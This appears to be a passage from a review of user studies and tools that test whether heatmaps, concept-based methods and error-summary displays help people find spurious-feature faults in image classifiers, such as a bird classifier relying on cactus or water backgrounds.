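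The same series of tests showed that heatmaps can contain evidence of a background fault. The researchers trained a classifier on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals with 97% accuracy, and heatmaps highlighted the background. In the quality testers' task, however, this evidence wasn't enough for a reliable decision.

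### Faults that the auditor doesn't suspect

A heatmap may not reveal a fault that the auditor doesn't already suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who checks a classifier for knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. If she suspects the tag, she can collect X-rays that contain it and see whether the heatmap marks it. Otherwise, she may look only at X-rays without a tag, where the heatmap has no tag to mark.

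To study this, the researchers planted three spurious features in training pictures: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then checked that the classifier had really come to depend on the planted feature. They took pictures without the feature that the classifier had placed in other classes, added the feature, and counted how many switched to the class associated with it:

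spurious score = pictures that switch to the associated class / pictures tested

Suppose an auditor pastes a fence behind 100 birds that a classifier has not labelled "House Wren". If the classifier then labels 90 of them "House Wren", its score is 0.90. The researchers called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.10 for every planted feature and class.

Explanations for pictures without the planted feature did not conclusively distinguish spurious classifiers, which relied on that feature, from normal ones. On pictures with the feature, heatmaps could reveal a tag or stripes but were less effective for blur. Heatmaps could also raise false alarms by marking the feature when the classifier did not rely on it.

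The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They explicitly warned a random subset about possible spurious features. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three additions: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept such as stripes.

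None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless they had received the warning. Even then, only the TCAV scores helped, and only for visible features. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought to define, so it can help an auditor confirm a suspicion about fences but not form one.

The husky results look more encouraging partly because that task was easier. The clue was the whole background, half of the labels were visibly wrong, and participants only had to predict labels. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown spurious features. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The score can show that explanations from sound and faulty models differ, but not whether an auditor would notice the difference.

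### A heatmap that gives the answer away

Poor heatmaps may have caused some of these failures. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, therefore included an artificial "oracle" heatmap, drawn by simple rules to point people to the right answer. If people did badly even with this heatmap, the way software computes heatmaps could not be the only cause.

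The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and analysed the answers of 42, about six per group. In one task, participants compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on cars, vans and trucks instead, so it was effectively a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both classifiers' predictions and confidence scores, then judged which classifier was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures.

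In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the classifier had detected a bus or train, and some other object if it had not. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change one classifier's answer. Some people saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test questions.

| Heatmap | Better classifier chosen | Effect of blur predicted |
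|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No heatmap made a significant difference. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed even a large benefit, which Im and colleagues partly acknowledge. Still, people with the oracle beside every question chose the better classifier only about three-quarters of the time, though a clear hint should allow a near-perfect score. Participants interpreted the highlights in many ways. One who saw the oracle with the examples thought a classifier looked for "long horizontal smears".

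In their written descriptions, five of the 12 people with the oracle said the classifiers handled cars differently, compared with one of the six without a heatmap and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. (These counts follow from the published percentages and group sizes.) So the oracle may have helped people describe the fault, even though it didn't significantly improve their choices.

In the blur task, the heatmaps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. Blurring never changed a prediction that there was no bus or train. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this, compared with three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and four of the 12 with the oracle. The difference between no heatmaps and SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test), though only six people had no heatmaps. One of those six described the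 car detector and its rival by tallying their errors. An auditor may learn more from such a tally than from heatmaps.

### Eighteen audits of a bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), machine-learning practitioners examined a classifier for ten bird species in 18 one-hour sessions and decided whether it was ready for use. They could see heatmaps for single pictures and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier mistook each species for another. They could also search for named features and read a description of how each species should look.

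Another display listed the features that the classifier appeared to use across many pictures. To make the list, online workers named what the heatmaps highlighted, and software counted how often each feature occurred with each label. For example, if the heatmap covers a cactus in 20 of 100 pictures labelled "Gila Woodpecker", the list shows 20% for the cactus. If only five of those 20 labels are correct, the list also shows an accuracy of 25%, which suggests that the cactus is misleading the classifier.

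The researchers had planted several faults:

- All the Gila Woodpeckers in the training set had a cactus in the picture, and no other species did. The classifier then made mistakes on test pictures where this no longer held.
- The classifier recognised Hooded Mergansers by water. Because the test pictures also had water, its labels were still correct.
- It recognised Pine Grosbeaks by the red of the males and often mistook the yellow females for American Goldfinches.

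Participants identified an average of 3.5 faults and suitable corrections, and up to seven. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much the explanations helped, because no group worked without them and the researchers prompted participants to discuss four particular failures after they had explored on their own. The published plots also leave out three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two faults, because they approached the task in a way the tool didn't support.

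Faults were hardest to find when the model's labels were correct. Participants usually started from the errors in the confusion matrix and questioned species with high accuracy only when someone prompted them or they came across the problem by accident. Some assumed that any feature that led to a correct label must be sound, and judged the features that led to wrong labels against it.

Other auditors drew conclusions from too few pictures. One decided early that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked at more species only to confirm this, and missed other faults. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The bias favoured the auditor's own theory here, rather than the classifier's answer as it does when people review single labels.

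All but one participant preferred pictures to text, which they found slower and more demanding to read. However, the text named bird parts that they couldn't identify from a heatmap, and the list of features gave them a quick overview. Five participants used that list and their own knowledge to quickly spot suspicious features, such as cactus and water. But the list could mislead people when an interesting feature occurred in only a few pictures, so they had to check it against individual heatmaps.

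### Displays that summarise many errors

An auditor can also look for patterns without knowing which pixels influenced the model. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, tested displays that help people search a large collection for errors. Their system, Sprite, classified frames from 40 minutes of video of a hospital building site. One of its models classified how large a worker appeared in the frame, and another located the workers.

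A timeline showed how each model's predictions changed over the video. A sudden drop in confidence, or a label that flickered while the scene stayed the same, suggested an error. A scatterplot compared two models, so a user could find frames where one model detected a worker and the other predicted "no worker". Both displays narrowed down where to look for errors, but neither explained a prediction.

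Twenty employees of a large technology company spent 20 minutes per model searching for errors. Half of them used only written queries, with a researcher's help, and half could also use the displays. Song and colleagues sorted the suspected causes into 11 patterns, such as motion blur and poor light. The totals in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages for each pattern.

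| Model and measure | Queries only | Queries and displays |
|---|---|---|
| Worker size, images collected by the group | 70 | 223 |
| Worker size, patterns found per person | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Worker location, images collected by the group | 159 | 357 |
| Worker location, patterns found per person | 4.7 | 7.0 |

The number of patterns found is more informative than the number of images collected, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a timeline makes it easy to collect many of them at once. People with the displays found about 50% more patterns than people without them and reported significantly less mental demand and effort. Song and colleagues did not test the counts for statistical significance or report how many collected images were not errors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

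For an auditor, the main limitation of these displays is that they direct people to wrong predictions, while a systematic fault can also produce correct ones. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow and every wolf in the collection is on snow, it can label them all correctly, and a timeline of its confidence may show nothing unusual.

#### Written reports on a classifier's biases

*DEXTER* takes a different approach and doesn't need a collection of pictures. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, start with a class and use the classifier's own responses to search for words that describe what it responds to:

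1. Software fills the gaps in a short text prompt.
2. An image generator draws a picture from the prompt.
3. The classifier scores the picture for the chosen class, and the software adjusts the prompt to raise the score.
4. A vision-language model captions 50 of the resulting pictures.
5. A language model reads the captions and writes a report on the features and biases it finds.

Finding the prompt takes about ten minutes per class. In one ImageNet classifier, the five strongest features for "dog sled" were all spurious, and none included a sled. A reader of a report like this doesn't have to choose suitable photographs or find a pattern in dozens of heatmaps.

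The researchers tested the reports on classifiers that sorted faces into people in their twenties and people in their fifties. They trained one on a balanced set of men and women and another on a set with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. One hundred online workers read the reports and rated qualities such as accuracy and clarity, giving an average of 4.01 out of 5. The researchers had told the workers about the biases in the data, so the workers could judge whether a report matched what they knew, but the study did not test whether the report would have led them to find the bias.

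A test without human readers gives better evidence that *DEXTER* finds real faults. A standard classifier for blond hair was right about only 47.7% of the images in its weakest group, because few of the blond people in its training pictures were men. Carnemolla and colleagues used *DEXTER*'s words to identify such groups and trained a new classifier to do well on all of them. Accuracy in the weakest group rose to 91.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.7%.

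### Tools that search for concepts

*DEXTER* describes faults as concepts, meaning features that a person could name, such as snow or water, as do many newer tools. *CUBIC* (2025) argues that heatmaps make systematic biases hard to identify because they don't connect a decision to such concepts. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reached a similar view after working on the husky, leaf and fox experiments. His method, CRAFT, extracts the concepts that a classifier uses and estimates how important each one is. Unlike TCAV, it doesn't require the auditor to define the concepts in advance.

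Direct tests with people are still small. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious. They worked with PIP-Net, the classifier that draws boxes around matching parts, and with a concept bottleneck model, which bases its label on scores for named concepts. Marking concepts on a list is easier than noticing an unsuspected one in a set of photographs, so a good result would mainly show that people can judge concepts that software has already found.

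Other researchers want software to do more of the judging. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that inspection by people doesn't scale, and proposes a rule based on measuring how strongly the classifier relies on a feature and how often that feature appears with the class in unbiased pictures.

| | Often appears with the class | Rarely appears with the class |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on it | Probably a sound feature | Probably spurious |
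| Classifier doesn't rely on it | Present but not used to decide | Not relevant |

The rule depends on unbiased pictures. If the auditor's collection has the same bias as the training set, snow will appear with most of the wolves and look like a sound feature. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), shortcuts can stay hidden in this way until the classifier is in use. The paper's method proposes likely spurious concepts without bias labels. Suppressing those concepts substantially improved accuracy for the weakest groups on two standard test collections, which is evidence that at least some of the proposals were right.

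Someone still has to decide whether a concept is a legitimate reason for a label. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro to make this decision and found that many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. Using Gemini for this makes large audits cheaper, but any mistake it makes about relevance carries over into the results.

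*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that a classifier's unusual behaviour can be rare but clinically valid, so experts often have to inspect it. Bird classifiers also need this kind of expert judgement. If a classifier uses reeds to recognise Marsh Wrens, an ornithologist may accept the reeds as evidence of habitat for one purpose but reject them for another, such as finding wrens that have strayed from the marsh.
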